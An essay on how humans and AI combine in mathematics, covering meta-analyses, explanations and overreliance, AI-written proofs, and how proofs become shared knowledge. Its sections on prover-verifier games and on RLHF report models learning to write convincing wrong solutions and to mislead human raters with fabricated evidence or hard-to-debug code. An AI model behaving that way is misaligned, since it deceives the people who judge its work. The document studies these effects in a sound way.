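*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experimental studies and found that, on average, people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. If people and AI make different mistakes, they could do better together than either alone by catching each other's. The combination brought gains when the people were better than the AI and losses when the AI was better, as we would expect from the override model.

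Most of those studies tested older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Their October results cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 70th percentile. But they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the 0.35 figure is less certain.

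The 2026 review calls the gain over people alone "human augmentation". This is augmentation in Engelbart's sense, since the studies measured people while they had the AI. Its authors note that their estimates don't establish what happens to people's learning or skills over time.

These partnerships also disappoint for reasons other than overreliance. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays. The AI was an image classifier from 2019, and its predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. Along with the X-rays, the radiologists sometimes saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' diagnoses with the combined judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

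The history helped, but the AI did not improve diagnoses on average. The radiologists moved their estimates towards its predictions, and their diagnoses improved when those predictions were very confident but got worse when they were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which is the opposite of overreliance, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own even though both came from the same image.

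The second mistake can make a radiologist too confident in a diagnosis. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of disease before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist sees a shadow that makes the odds 4 to 1 in favor of disease, and the AI also reports odds of 4 to 1. If the two findings are independent, she should multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or about a 94% chance of disease. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 4 to 1, or an 80% chance.

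Agarwal and colleagues show that double counting could have made a radiologist's diagnoses worse, but underweighting the AI could not have done so by itself. They conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should give most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. Even trained professionals find it hard to combine a forecast with their own knowledge, as one should with Alice's rain forecasts.

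Mathematicians could easily make the same mistake. They and the AI have learned from the same papers, so if both find a lemma plausible, they may be relying on the same familiar pattern. In that case, their agreement provides little more evidence than one opinion alone.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations people can check

Early studies seemed to show that people decide better when an AI explains its answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, even if it didn't help them judge its answers.

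Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems that were about as accurate as their participants. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short argument for the LSAT questions.

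On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People with the AI were right 89% of the time when they saw only its confidence and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting its answer. Such explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out. In the model's terms, *f* and *h* both fell. The book reviews were a partial exception, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were so obvious that people learned to distrust it.

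In the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, studies in which the AI explained its answers showed larger gains over people working alone. This finding has the same problem, because the explanations may have helped people judge the answers or may have persuaded them to accept answers from an AI that was more accurate than they were.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that people ignore explanations when reading them takes as much effort as doing the task. They asked people to find the right exit from mazes with four possible exits, with help from an AI that chose correctly 80% of the time. The explanation was a line from the start to the AI's chosen exit, and the line went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

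The line made no difference to overreliance on small and medium-sized mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help on the medium-sized ones. It reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. These mazes are tedious to solve, but following a line and looking for a broken wall is easy. In further experiments, people overrelied on the AI more often when the explanation was a list of directions such as "left, up, right", and less often when a correct answer paid more. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to check by weighing the effort against the benefit.

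Fok and Weld generalized this, arguing that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. When an AI classifies a review as positive or negative, a highlighted phrase shows which words influenced it, but not whether the review is positive overall. A line drawn through a maze does let people verify the answer, because a path is hard to find but easy to check. Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier studies. In 21, people working with an AI and its explanations did no better than whichever of the two, the people or the AI, did better alone. In three, they did better, but they did just as well without the explanations. In the other five, the explanations let people check the answer, and people with the AI and its explanations did better than either alone.

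Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations people could check. They put the LSAT arguments, for example, in the group that people could not check. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, have since tested LSAT questions again with explanations written by ChatGPT-5. They chose questions so that the AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right, while people who also saw its explanations got 72.5% right, better than the AI itself. The people who saw explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers (89% instead of 63%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (48% instead of 28%).

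Explanations adapted from those Bansal used brought people to only 55.5%, and participants found them less clear than ChatGPT's. So whether people can check an argument may depend on how well it is written, though each group had only 20 people. The same researchers also tested people on visual puzzles in which they chose the missing piece of a pattern. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37% to 50%. Adding an explanation left accuracy at 49% but made people more confident.

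The experiment closest to mathematics used problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates who had studied these subjects but could not be expected to solve such hard problems. Each person judged eight AI answers, of which four were right. The accuracy figures for each group imply these rates of rejection:

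| What people saw with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 39% |
| An argument for the answer | 42% | 25% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 45% | 24% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 48% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 53% | 32% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the usual kinds of explanation persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support only part of this. An argument for the answer made people accept slightly more wrong answers but many more right ones. People who saw the AI's full reasoning were correct 60% of the time overall, the same as those who saw arguments on both sides. Each group had 25 people, so small differences mean little, but no explanation led people to reject much more than half of the wrong answers.

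### Is mathematics the best case?

Mathematics seems ideal for the kind of explanation that Fok and Weld recommend, since a proof that takes decades to find may take only an afternoon to follow. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is like a line through a maze, because anyone who can do the calculation can check it. Fok and Weld add that an explanation doesn't have to describe how the AI reached its answer, as long as people can use it to verify the answer. Mathematicians have always treated proofs this way, accepting them even though the published version usually leaves out the false starts that led to it.

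But finding a mistake tells people less than confirming that there is none. A line through a wall doesn't show that the AI chose the wrong exit, and a mistake in a proof doesn't show that the theorem is false. The people who checked Masullo's manuscript learned that his argument failed, but not whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. A reader who rejects a flawed proof of a research problem usually has no answer of her own, so she can only leave the problem open.

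Long proofs are hard to check even when every step is easy. Suppose a careful reader wrongly objects to one correct step in 1,000. She will raise at least one false objection to about 2% of correct proofs with 20 steps, but to about 86% of correct proofs with 2,000 steps. Her objection to a long proof is therefore only weak evidence that the proof is wrong. She can recheck each objection, but that takes time, and she may be tempted to skim.

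Skimming is especially risky when readers already believe the conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people chains of AI reasoning that contained deliberate errors. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the conclusion, and those who agreed more strongly noticed fewer errors. Nearly every number theorist believed the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had proved it, so they could easily have missed a subtle gap in a prose proof. This is a good reason to have proof assistants check long proofs.

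A reader also needs enough background. Fok and Weld take this condition from research on group problem-solving, where people who can't find a solution must know enough to recognize one. Almost anyone can see that the coloring argument for the domino puzzle is correct, but few people could recognize a correct argument about theta lifts. An author can add the missing background to the explanation, as Rubinstein did for the Riemann proof, but the explanation may then be hundreds of pages long, which makes length a problem again.

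Checking a proof with a proof assistant doesn't depend on a person's background or stamina, but the assistant can still accept a proof of the wrong statement. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose someone wants a theorem about all integers *a* and *b* for which *a* − *b* is negative, but the AI mistakenly states it for natural numbers with this subtraction. No pair then meets the condition, so the theorem is true whatever it claims about *a* and *b*. Lean would accept the proof, and a person who checked every step would find nothing wrong.

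People can still have an advantage over AI in catching this sort of error, because they know what they meant. If a person can tell 95% of the time whether a formal statement matches her intention, and the AI can tell 90% of the time, the threshold for overriding falls to about 0.5, so she would do better to follow her own judgment every time. But she needs to understand the formal statement, and an explanation can help. If she asks why the theorem about *a* and *b* is true, a good answer is that no pair meets its condition, and she should see at once that it is the wrong theorem. Demski's questions to Claude exposed gaps in much the same way.

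## Whether AI can do the explaining

Demski put his questions to the same AI that had written the proofs. If AI can explain mathematics as well as it can prove theorems, the people who explain it could become less valuable even as explanation becomes more valuable. Grant Sanderson, who explains mathematics for a living, used to expect mathematicians to end up doing a job like his once machines proved the theorems. He told Dwarkesh Patel that he now thinks AI will probably explain better than most people.

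### Why Sanderson changed his mind

His main reason is that people with very original ideas, such as Albert Einstein, Claude Shannon and Richard Feynman, have often been very clear writers. Perhaps the same ability produces both the ideas and the clear writing, in which case an AI that can find the right new idea should also be able to explain it.

There are exceptions, such as Galois's papers and Thurston's early ones on foliations, which most readers couldn't follow. We also remember clear authors partly because people could read them, so a list of famous ones makes the ability to do mathematics and the ability to explain it look more closely linked than they are. The link may also depend on being human. A person can't keep 2,000 steps in mind, so to prove something hard they usually have to find a compact way of thinking about it, which they can then explain to others. An AI that can manage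 all 2,000 steps has less need to find one.

Still, nobody has given a good reason why AI could never explain well. Barak warns on the blog Windows on Theory that anyone who thinks AI is inherently incapable of writing exposition is "bound to be disappointed". Sanderson's complaints are about current AI explanations, which he compares to Wikipedia pages, partly as high praise. But Wikipedia's editors make sure that every sentence is correct, while a good teacher may say something slightly wrong and fix it later. With the domino puzzle, a teacher might let students believe for ten minutes that equal numbers of black and white squares guarantee a tiling, and then show them a board where this fails because a corner square is cut off from the rest.

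Sanderson also describes three levels of explainer. Suppose a student working on the domino puzzle asks how many places there are to put the first domino. An AI would probably just give the correct answer, 108. A good teacher would tell her to forget about counting positions and look at the colors. The best teachers use the student's own approach, and might tell her to put dominoes wherever she likes and count the black and white squares left after each one. She would soon notice that the two counts always differ by two.

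To do this, a teacher has to work out what the student is thinking. Patel gives a more modest example of the same skill: writing a good flashcard, which requires guessing what someone will be thinking when they see it three months later. The researcher Andy Matuschak and a collaborator tried many ways of getting AI models to write good flashcards, including extra training, without much success. Sanderson doesn't find this surprising, since people can use their own minds as a model of someone else's, and an AI's works very differently. He also thinks that in five years AI might be better than teachers at working out what a student is thinking. Patel and Sanderson were giving their impressions as heavy users of AI some months ago, and models have improved since.

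### Choosing what deserves attention

Even if AI explains better than he does, Sanderson expects to go on doing something like his present job. He spends much of his time on a video deciding what is worth saying, though people assume that most of it goes into the animations. He likes the idea that mathematicians will become more like museum curators. In this comparison, the AI has made the art and can explain it, but visitors still want help choosing what to look at. He thinks they will want that help from a person they trust, even if an AI would choose better, because people become interested in things through other people. For the same reason, he expects teaching to be one of the most stable careers of the next fifty years.

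Patel describes a way of studying that fits this division of labor. To learn about chaos theory, he split his screen into thirds for Steven Strogatz's textbook, Strogatz's lectures, and a chatbot. Strogatz had already decided which ideas to introduce, in what order, and which problems would motivate each one. Patel used the chatbot to clear up small confusions. Sanderson often just asks an AI whom to read. Once he asked for a well-illustrated video about semiconductors, and Claude recommended one by 3Blue1Brown, his own channel, though he had never made one. The link led to a good video by somebody else.

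Researchers use AI for this kind of help too. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Najib Idrissi (2026), a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, writes that he uses AI models to explain unfamiliar mathematics, among other tasks. He finds that the models still need considerable supervision.

People will need more help choosing what to study as results multiply, because nobody can study hundreds of new theorems released in a day. But they may not insist on getting that help from a person. Recommendation software already chooses much of what people watch, and a curator who picks a theorem could have an AI write the explanation. So Sanderson makes a reasonable case that people will go on choosing and motivating, but this doesn't protect human explainers much. Curators also need to understand a good deal of mathematics, or they will be deferring to AI about what is important.

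### Friction

Tao has been more critical of how AI writes. In his essay from the congress, he grants that the spelling, grammar and formatting are nearly flawless. But he complains that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new idea, or even obscure it. He says they also often fail to explain how the result relates to earlier work or to give an overview that would help a reader decide whether to continue.

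Tao expects AI to improve at all of this, which worries him. If a person struggled with part of a proof, the text usually shows it, perhaps through an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph that the author has clearly rewritten several times. Tao calls these traces "natural friction", and thinks they show readers where to slow down. An AI that fixes typos and clumsy sentences may remove these traces as well.

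Tao's example is a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, an analyst and Fields medalist. Tao reproduces the page with the notes he made as a young and very frustrated reader. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and in time he looked forward to reading them.

This shows that a text can be hard to read and still teach someone a great deal, but not that the difficulty helped. Tao might have learned the same things faster from a clearer account of Bourgain's ideas. He was also an exceptional reader, and others may have given up.

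Authors can also tell readers where the difficulty is. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested AI on a problem from Sucharit Sarkar of UCLA, who described how he and his coauthors had solved it. The problem asks whether every space of a certain kind can be shrunk to a point. Sarkar and his coauthors proved in about an hour that every loop in such a space can be shrunk, then spent two or three hours trying to prove the same for spheres. When they gave up and looked for a counterexample, they found one immediately. Readers of his account learn that the argument for loops is easy, and that it seems to extend to spheres but doesn't.

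An AI could write a story like that, but to make it useful, the AI would have to know where people get stuck, which may not be where the AI did. A record of its failed attempts would be a good start. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, Tao recommends that authors describe what they tried and what didn't work, and says that current AI tools are "very opaque about their process". This opacity is partly the companies' choice. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that only ten of the hundreds of proofs OpenAI released in October came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

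### What referees thought of AI-written proofs

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI on research problems that they have solved but not yet published. For the second batch, in May and June 2026, they chose ten problems with human proofs of at most eight pages. Four AI systems had 24 hours to solve them without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others were built by university teams on top of commercial models. The organizers gave the 39 solutions to thirty expert referees, two or three per solution, without telling them which system had written each one.

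Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that passed, meaning that it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. In all, 17 of the 39 solutions passed. But the organizers had told referees that a correct and comprehensible solution should pass however badly written it was, so a pass says little about the explanation. The referees' comments say much more:

| Solution | Verdict | The writing |
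|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Minor revisions | Good, perhaps slightly better than a typical human solution |
| Problem 1, UCLA's system | Minor revisions | At times so pedantic that it was hard to follow |
| Problem 6, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Essentially flawless | "Conceptual underpinnings stripped out" |
| Problem 8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Rejected | Generally lucid, but missing the most crucial step |

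UCLA's system, which was built on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, cost $189 to run on the first problem, while ChatGPT alone cost $13 and wrote the clearer solution. In another proof, UCLA's system explained the obvious step that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1.

Abouzaid and colleagues report a recurring complaint much like Tao's. The AI systems handled routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes claiming that a key step followed from "standard arguments". This can happen for two reasons. In the rejected solution to problem 8, the system had no argument for the hard step, so it had nothing to explain. A better prover would fix that. In a correct solution to problem 5, about the long-run behavior of a random process, the system found the new estimate on which the proof mainly depended but didn't explain its importance before proving it.

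Some of the writing was good. One system answered Sarkar's question by finding a space of the right kind that is a sphere. Any loop on a sphere can be shrunk to a point, but the sphere itself can't be, so a topologist can immediately see what goes wrong. One reviewer thought most topologists would choose this approach. None of the four systems drew a picture, though mathematicians would expect one in this subject.

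Problem 3 shows that leaving out context can also weaken the mathematics. Take some weights that add up to 1, and keep each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The problem asks for which values of *p* the chance of keeping a total weight of at least *p* is always at least *p*. With three equal weights and *p* = 0.4, you have to keep at least two of the three, and the chance of that is

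$$3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 + 0.4^3 = 0.352.$$

This is less than 0.4, so the claim fails for *p* = 0.4. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, suspect the claim is true whenever *p* is at most 1/3. Their main idea was to connect it with a 1980s conjecture about choosing groups of numbers whose sum is not negative. A weak form of that conjecture, which another mathematician had already proved, settled the problem for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

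ProofCouncil, built by a team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, proved the claim for certain fractions, including 2/7, 2/9 and so on, a result the referees thought was new. Its main tool was the same old conjecture in a slightly different form, but it didn't make this connection and so missed the result for small *p*. It could have proved more if it had checked how its tool related to earlier work, as a good expositor would.

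For the third batch, in October, First Proof scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (*Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). ProofCouncil, now using newer models, solved nine of the ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. But First Proof (2026) still called the exposition "generally weak". In *From Solvers to Research* (2026), Jiang, Liang and colleagues point out that a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition, and only four earned full marks. This gap between correctness and exposition is the best evidence, at least for now, against Sanderson's idea that proving and explaining come from the same ability. Citations had improved more than exposition.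 Referees found them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

These tests probably underestimate how well AI can explain. In the second batch, ChatGPT was told to write a complete and rigorous proof with careful lemmas, not an account that would help a reader see the idea. The referees also couldn't ask it questions, and answering them is one of the things AI does best. The human solutions had already been refereed, and some authors had revised theirs in response.

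Readers of OpenAI's October release had very different experiences. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote, in a passage theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on Mathstodon, that a senior colleague had tried to read the solution to one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer reports recognizing one of his own favorite tricks in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. He called the solutions deeply creative. Sauer could see the trick because he already knew it, but readers who have never met it need someone to point it out and explain why it works in both places.

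### From Lean to prose

When AI proves something in Lean, somebody has to turn the code into an explanation. A Lean proof of the fact about odd numbers takes only a few lines. It goes step by step from n to n + 1 and uses a command that does the algebra automatically. A faithful translation would be "by induction and algebra". The file doesn't contain the picture of borders around a square of dots, which shows why the result is true.

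An AI could easily add that picture, because people have drawn it many times. Nobody has drawn the equivalent for the hardest part of the Riemann proof, so an AI explaining that part has to come up with one. It also has to decide which of the many steps a reader can skip, and Lean is little help with this, because a proof assistant must check every step. Jiang and colleagues treat translation from formal to ordinary mathematics as a separate task, and warn that success at other kinds of translation doesn't imply success at this one.

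People often still do the writing. Jiang and colleagues describe a paper whose mathematical content came from an AI agent called Aletheia, while people rewrote the text and added the introduction. Jiang and colleagues also counted entries in a public record of AI work on Erdős's problems. At the end of June, it listed AI help with formalization for 184 problems and with rewriting or exposition for nine. Volunteers record what interests them, so the gap may mainly reflect how much less attention exposition gets.

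Lean also can't check whether an explanation is right. On the first problem of First Proof's second batch, ProofCouncil gave a correct proof that included a summary of its strategy. One referee found that the summary was "at best misleading" and might be false. The technical steps didn't depend on it, so Lean could have checked every step without detecting the problem. A reader who skipped the details and remembered the summary would have misunderstood why the theorem holds.

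### Training AI to write solutions that are easy to check

AI companies could try to train their models to explain better, but they would need a way to score the explanations. No program can determine whether a reader will understand a proof, though proof assistants can check that it is valid. Asking another AI to grade the writing may not work either. Sanderson notices that models can tell a good student essay from a mediocre one, but not from writing people would want to read.

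In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried rewarding a model for solutions that a weaker model could check. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* describes a game in which a small model, the verifier, reads a solution to a grade-school math problem and estimates how likely it is to be correct. A much stronger model, the prover, writes the solutions. It earns a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role.

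In each round, the researchers train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, then train the prover against the improved verifier. They use the prover's new solutions to train the verifier in the next round. If the helpful prover writes two correct solutions and the verifier rates one 90% likely to be right and the other 40%, the prover gets a higher reward for the first. Over time it learns to write solutions that the weaker model can follow. Training on the sneaky solutions keeps the verifier from accepting solutions that only look correct.

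Kirchner and colleagues then gave solutions to people who had little time to check them. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging its solutions as they had before. As training with the game went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. But the model trained for clarity gained only about half as much accuracy as one trained purely for correct answers, a gap the researchers called a legibility tax. People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so the same training had also produced a model that was good at making convincing mistakes.

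In research mathematics, it may be possible to avoid much of the tax by having one AI find a proof and check it with Lean, then having another rewrite it for a weaker reader. The rewrite can't make the theorem less true, so the second AI can concentrate on clarity, though somebody still has to check that the new version is a correct argument.

The harder problem is that a solution can be easy to check without explaining anything. A weak verifier could easily follow the brute-force search for the domino puzzle, because every step is simple. It might even rate the search higher than the coloring argument, which takes an insight to follow. Rewarding solutions that a weak model can check could therefore encourage the pedantry that First Proof's referees disliked.

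A better reward would depend on what the weaker model can do after reading an explanation. If it can solve the puzzle with strips of three after reading the coloring argument, the explanation has taught it something the search would not have. Schut's team did something similar in chess when they kept only the ideas that an early version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. But what helps a weaker AI may not help a person, so somebody would still have to test the explanations on people.

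### Wrong answers that persuade people

Companies already train models on human judgments. People compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they approve of. This works well as long as people can tell which answers are good. When they can't, the model may learn to give answers that win approval for other reasons.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in their 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.) They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or to a programming problem, was correct. People approved of the model's answers more often after training, but the answers were no more likely to be right. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage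 points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming ones. Although nobody had told the model to mislead anyone, it had learned, for example, to make up or select evidence for a wrong answer, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were harder for people to debug.

Both studies used old models on tasks far easier than research mathematics, so their numbers don't apply to today's systems. But the incentive to make explanations seem clear still does. Readers who rate an explanation right after finishing it can report only how clear it seemed. The Turkish students who used the hint tutor thought it had improved their exam results, but it hadn't. A company that trained a model on such ratings could easily get explanations that seem clear but teach little.

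It's unclear how serious this problem is with newer models. Their explanations helped people reject wrong answers to law-school questions but did little to help with engineering entrance problems. In mathematics, proof assistants remove the worst danger, because Lean rejects a proof of a false statement however fluent the argument for it is. But a persuasive explanation of a true theorem can still give the wrong reason, as ProofCouncil's summary does.

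### How to tell whether an AI has explained something

AI is already very good at explaining mathematics that people understood long ago, especially to someone who keeps asking questions. It can also write a clear account of a new proof, but not reliably. It is weakest at pointing out which step is new, connecting a result with earlier work, and working out why a particular reader is confused. These weaknesses matter most for results that nobody has explained before.

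Sanderson's prediction that AI will explain better than most people may already be true of written proofs, since many human papers are badly written. For a famous theorem, though, AI has to compete with the best explainers, because one excellent account can serve every reader. No person will write an account of most of the hundreds of results that AI now produces at a time, so a mediocre AI explanation of those is better than none.

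First Proof's scores can't show that AI has caught up with the best explainers, because they record what experts thought of the text, not what readers learned from it. A better experiment would use recent theorems that Lean has checked, so their truth is not in doubt. A good human expositor and an AI would each explain every theorem for mathematicians in a neighboring field. The researchers would randomly give each reader one of the two explanations, without naming its author, and allow everyone the same time.

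A month later, without the text, the readers would try to prove a variation of the theorem and pick out a false generalization from several true ones. They would also say which assumption the proof needs most and what goes wrong without it. Some explanations should contain a deliberate error about why the theorem holds, to see whether readers notice. A second version of the experiment could let readers question the author. This would test the AI at what it does best and the human at what Sanderson thinks the best teachers do.

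This would take more people than First Proof has used. If 40% of one group and 60% of the other could prove the variation, the researchers would need about 100 readers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use fewer readers if each read about several theorems. First Proof's next batch, in January 2027, could include a small trial. Before grading a correct solution for exposition, each referee would spend an hour trying to use its main idea on a related problem.

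## How the mathematical community turns proofs into shared knowledge

Even an excellent explanation helps only the people who read it. Before mathematicians as a group know a theorem, people have to check it, write it up, persuade others to use it, and eventually teach it to students. AI has greatly increased the supply of theorems, but much of this work still takes human time.

### From open problem to textbook

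Tao divides the work into five stages. He finds them by stating what mathematicians want from solving problems, then correcting that goal four times, each time because someone could achieve it and still do little good.

Tao's first version of the goal is to solve as many unsolved problems as possible. Pursuing only that would produce many wrong solutions, and mathematicians with public email addresses already receive plenty of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. The second version adds that the solutions must be verifiably correct, but an AI could achieve that with proofs that nobody understands. When Tao wrote his essay in August, a website that collects Erdős's problems had dozens of AI-written submissions. In many cases, no expert had volunteered to vouch for the proof, and some submitters said they weren't qualified to do so.

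So the third version adds an explanation that other mathematicians can understand. Because even a clear paper has no effect if nobody reads it, the fourth version adds that mathematicians should accept the result and use it in their own work. In the final version, the result also becomes part of the standard theory of its subject.

Tao's five stages are generation, verification, exposition, publication and canonicalization. In the last stage, mathematicians replace the first proof of a result with the best one. For example, students usually learn from Galois's theory, not Abel's original proof, why no formula solves every equation of degree five. Tao considers canonicalization the slowest and most valuable stage. AI depends on it too, because models learned mathematics from textbooks and papers that reflect centuries of such work.

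Mathematicians used to have little reason to spell all this out. Someone who solved a hard problem usually developed a new technique, attracted other researchers to it and trained students in it, so people could judge progress by counting solutions. Tao worries about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. He thinks AI makes this especially likely because generative models are good at producing answers that look satisfactory, and AI companies profit from achievements that are easy to count.

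Tao expects AI to speed up the first two stages the most. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, so developers have a clear target. Good exposition is harder to define, though he expects AI to get much better at it. Publication depends on other people's judgment, which authors and their tools can influence but can't provide themselves. Journals could use AI to filter out papers with missing references or incoherent writing, but Tao doesn't believe they can do without human referees. Canonicalization is even slower because a whole field has to agree on how to present a subject.

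### A backlog of proofs

Suppose 100 new proofs arrive in some field each month, and its members can digest 20 of them. After a year, 1,200 proofs have arrived, people have digested 240, and 960 are waiting. The field could try to improve on this by speeding up either side:

| Proofs arriving each month | Digested each month | Digested after a year | Waiting after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 240 | 960 |
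| 200 | 20 | 240 | 2,160 |
| 100 | 40 | 480 | 720 |

When far more proofs arrive than people can digest, doubling the rate of digestion doubles the flow of shared knowledge, while doubling the number of proofs adds nothing to it and more than doubles the backlog. This is the clearest reason to think that explanation matters more when proofs are plentiful. If only 10 proofs arrived each month, people could digest them all, and being able to digest 40 would not help.

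The example treats all proofs as equally valuable, which understates the benefit of generating more of them, because a larger supply gives people more to choose from. Suppose each proof has a score from 0 to 100 for how much people would learn from it, the scores are evenly spread, and people always pick the best. The best 20 of 100 proofs average about 90 points, for a total of 1,800. The best 20 of 200 average about 95, for a total of 1,900. The best 40 of 100 average about 80, for a total of 3,200. Doubling the number of proofs people digest therefore adds about 1,400 points, compared with about 100 for doubling the supply. The gap would be smaller if a few proofs were worth hundreds of ordinary ones, as they may well be. The calculation also assumes that people can recognize the best proofs before digesting them.

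A more important assumption is that digestion stays slow and human. AI has already started to speed it up by helping to produce Sernau's shorter versions of the Riemann proof and Rubinstein's guide. Tao may therefore have underestimated how much AI can do in the later stages.

Suppose digesting a proof takes ten days of work: six to work out what the proof says, and four to discuss it, relate it to other work and decide how to teach it. If AI reduced the six days to nothing, the same people could digest 50 proofs a month instead of 20, but half of the month's 100 new proofs would still end up in the backlog. To keep up, people would have to digest each proof in two days.

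If AI took over the remaining four days, it could clear the backlog without any person learning anything. The field would then have well-organized textbooks, but mathematicians' shared knowledge would depend on how much of the textbooks they read. They wouldn't all have to read everything. If 1,000 mathematicians each learned one of the 100 new results every month, ten people would understand each result and could explain it to the rest. The members of a field can therefore together know far more than any one of them, if enough people stay in the field and talk to each other.

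### Why explaining earns so little

Bessis says his best theorem is one he never wrote down. He announced it on the last slide of a conference talk, just after he had left academia to start a company, and hoped that a younger mathematician would work out the details. He later realized that claiming the result had removed anyone else's reason to write it up.

He calls this system the theorem economy, because mathematicians earn jobs and status by proving theorems first. He half-jokingly says that under its rules, definitions earn zero points, exposition earns negative points, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. Hardy thought "the men who make" were largely justified in their scorn for "the men who explain". A young mathematician with six months before she has to apply for jobs could prove a modest theorem of her own, or write an account that lets fifty people use somebody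 else's important one. The account would probably do mathematics more good, but she would be wise to prove the theorem.

AI can make this worse, as an episode from early 2026 shows. Maryna Viazovska had won a Fields Medal for work that included finding the densest way to pack spheres in 8 dimensions and, with others, in 24. Volunteers had spent years formalizing these results in Lean, and wanted to produce definitions and lemmas that others could reuse. Then the company Math Inc, which had built on their work, announced a complete formal proof of about 200,000 lines.

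The proof was correct, but it wasn't organized so that other proofs could build on it. Kontorovich, whom Bessis quotes, calls the missing step "canonization", making a one-off piece of code general, reusable and compatible with the rest of Mathlib. That can require changing the definitions and even the statement of the theorem. In Bessis's view, the company had taken the credit for being first and left no reward for anyone who cleaned up the proof. Patrick Massot, an expert in formal mathematics, advised young people to pick "less shiny projects" that companies were less likely to ruin. Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into Mathlib, which people can understand, and a second library of correct but unintelligible results that he calls "Mathslop".

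The Riemann proof suggests that Bessis is too pessimistic about famous results. Several people published guides to it within two weeks, even though the credit for proving it had already gone to someone else. A mathematics professor commented on Bessis's essay that colleagues don't seem to follow the rules of the theorem economy, but conceded that someone who isn't trying to settle old conjectures might not notice them. However, explaining a proof of the Riemann hypothesis attracts a lot of attention. The theorem economy does more damage to the hundreds of minor results that few people will ever hear about.

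### Rules for publishing AI proofs

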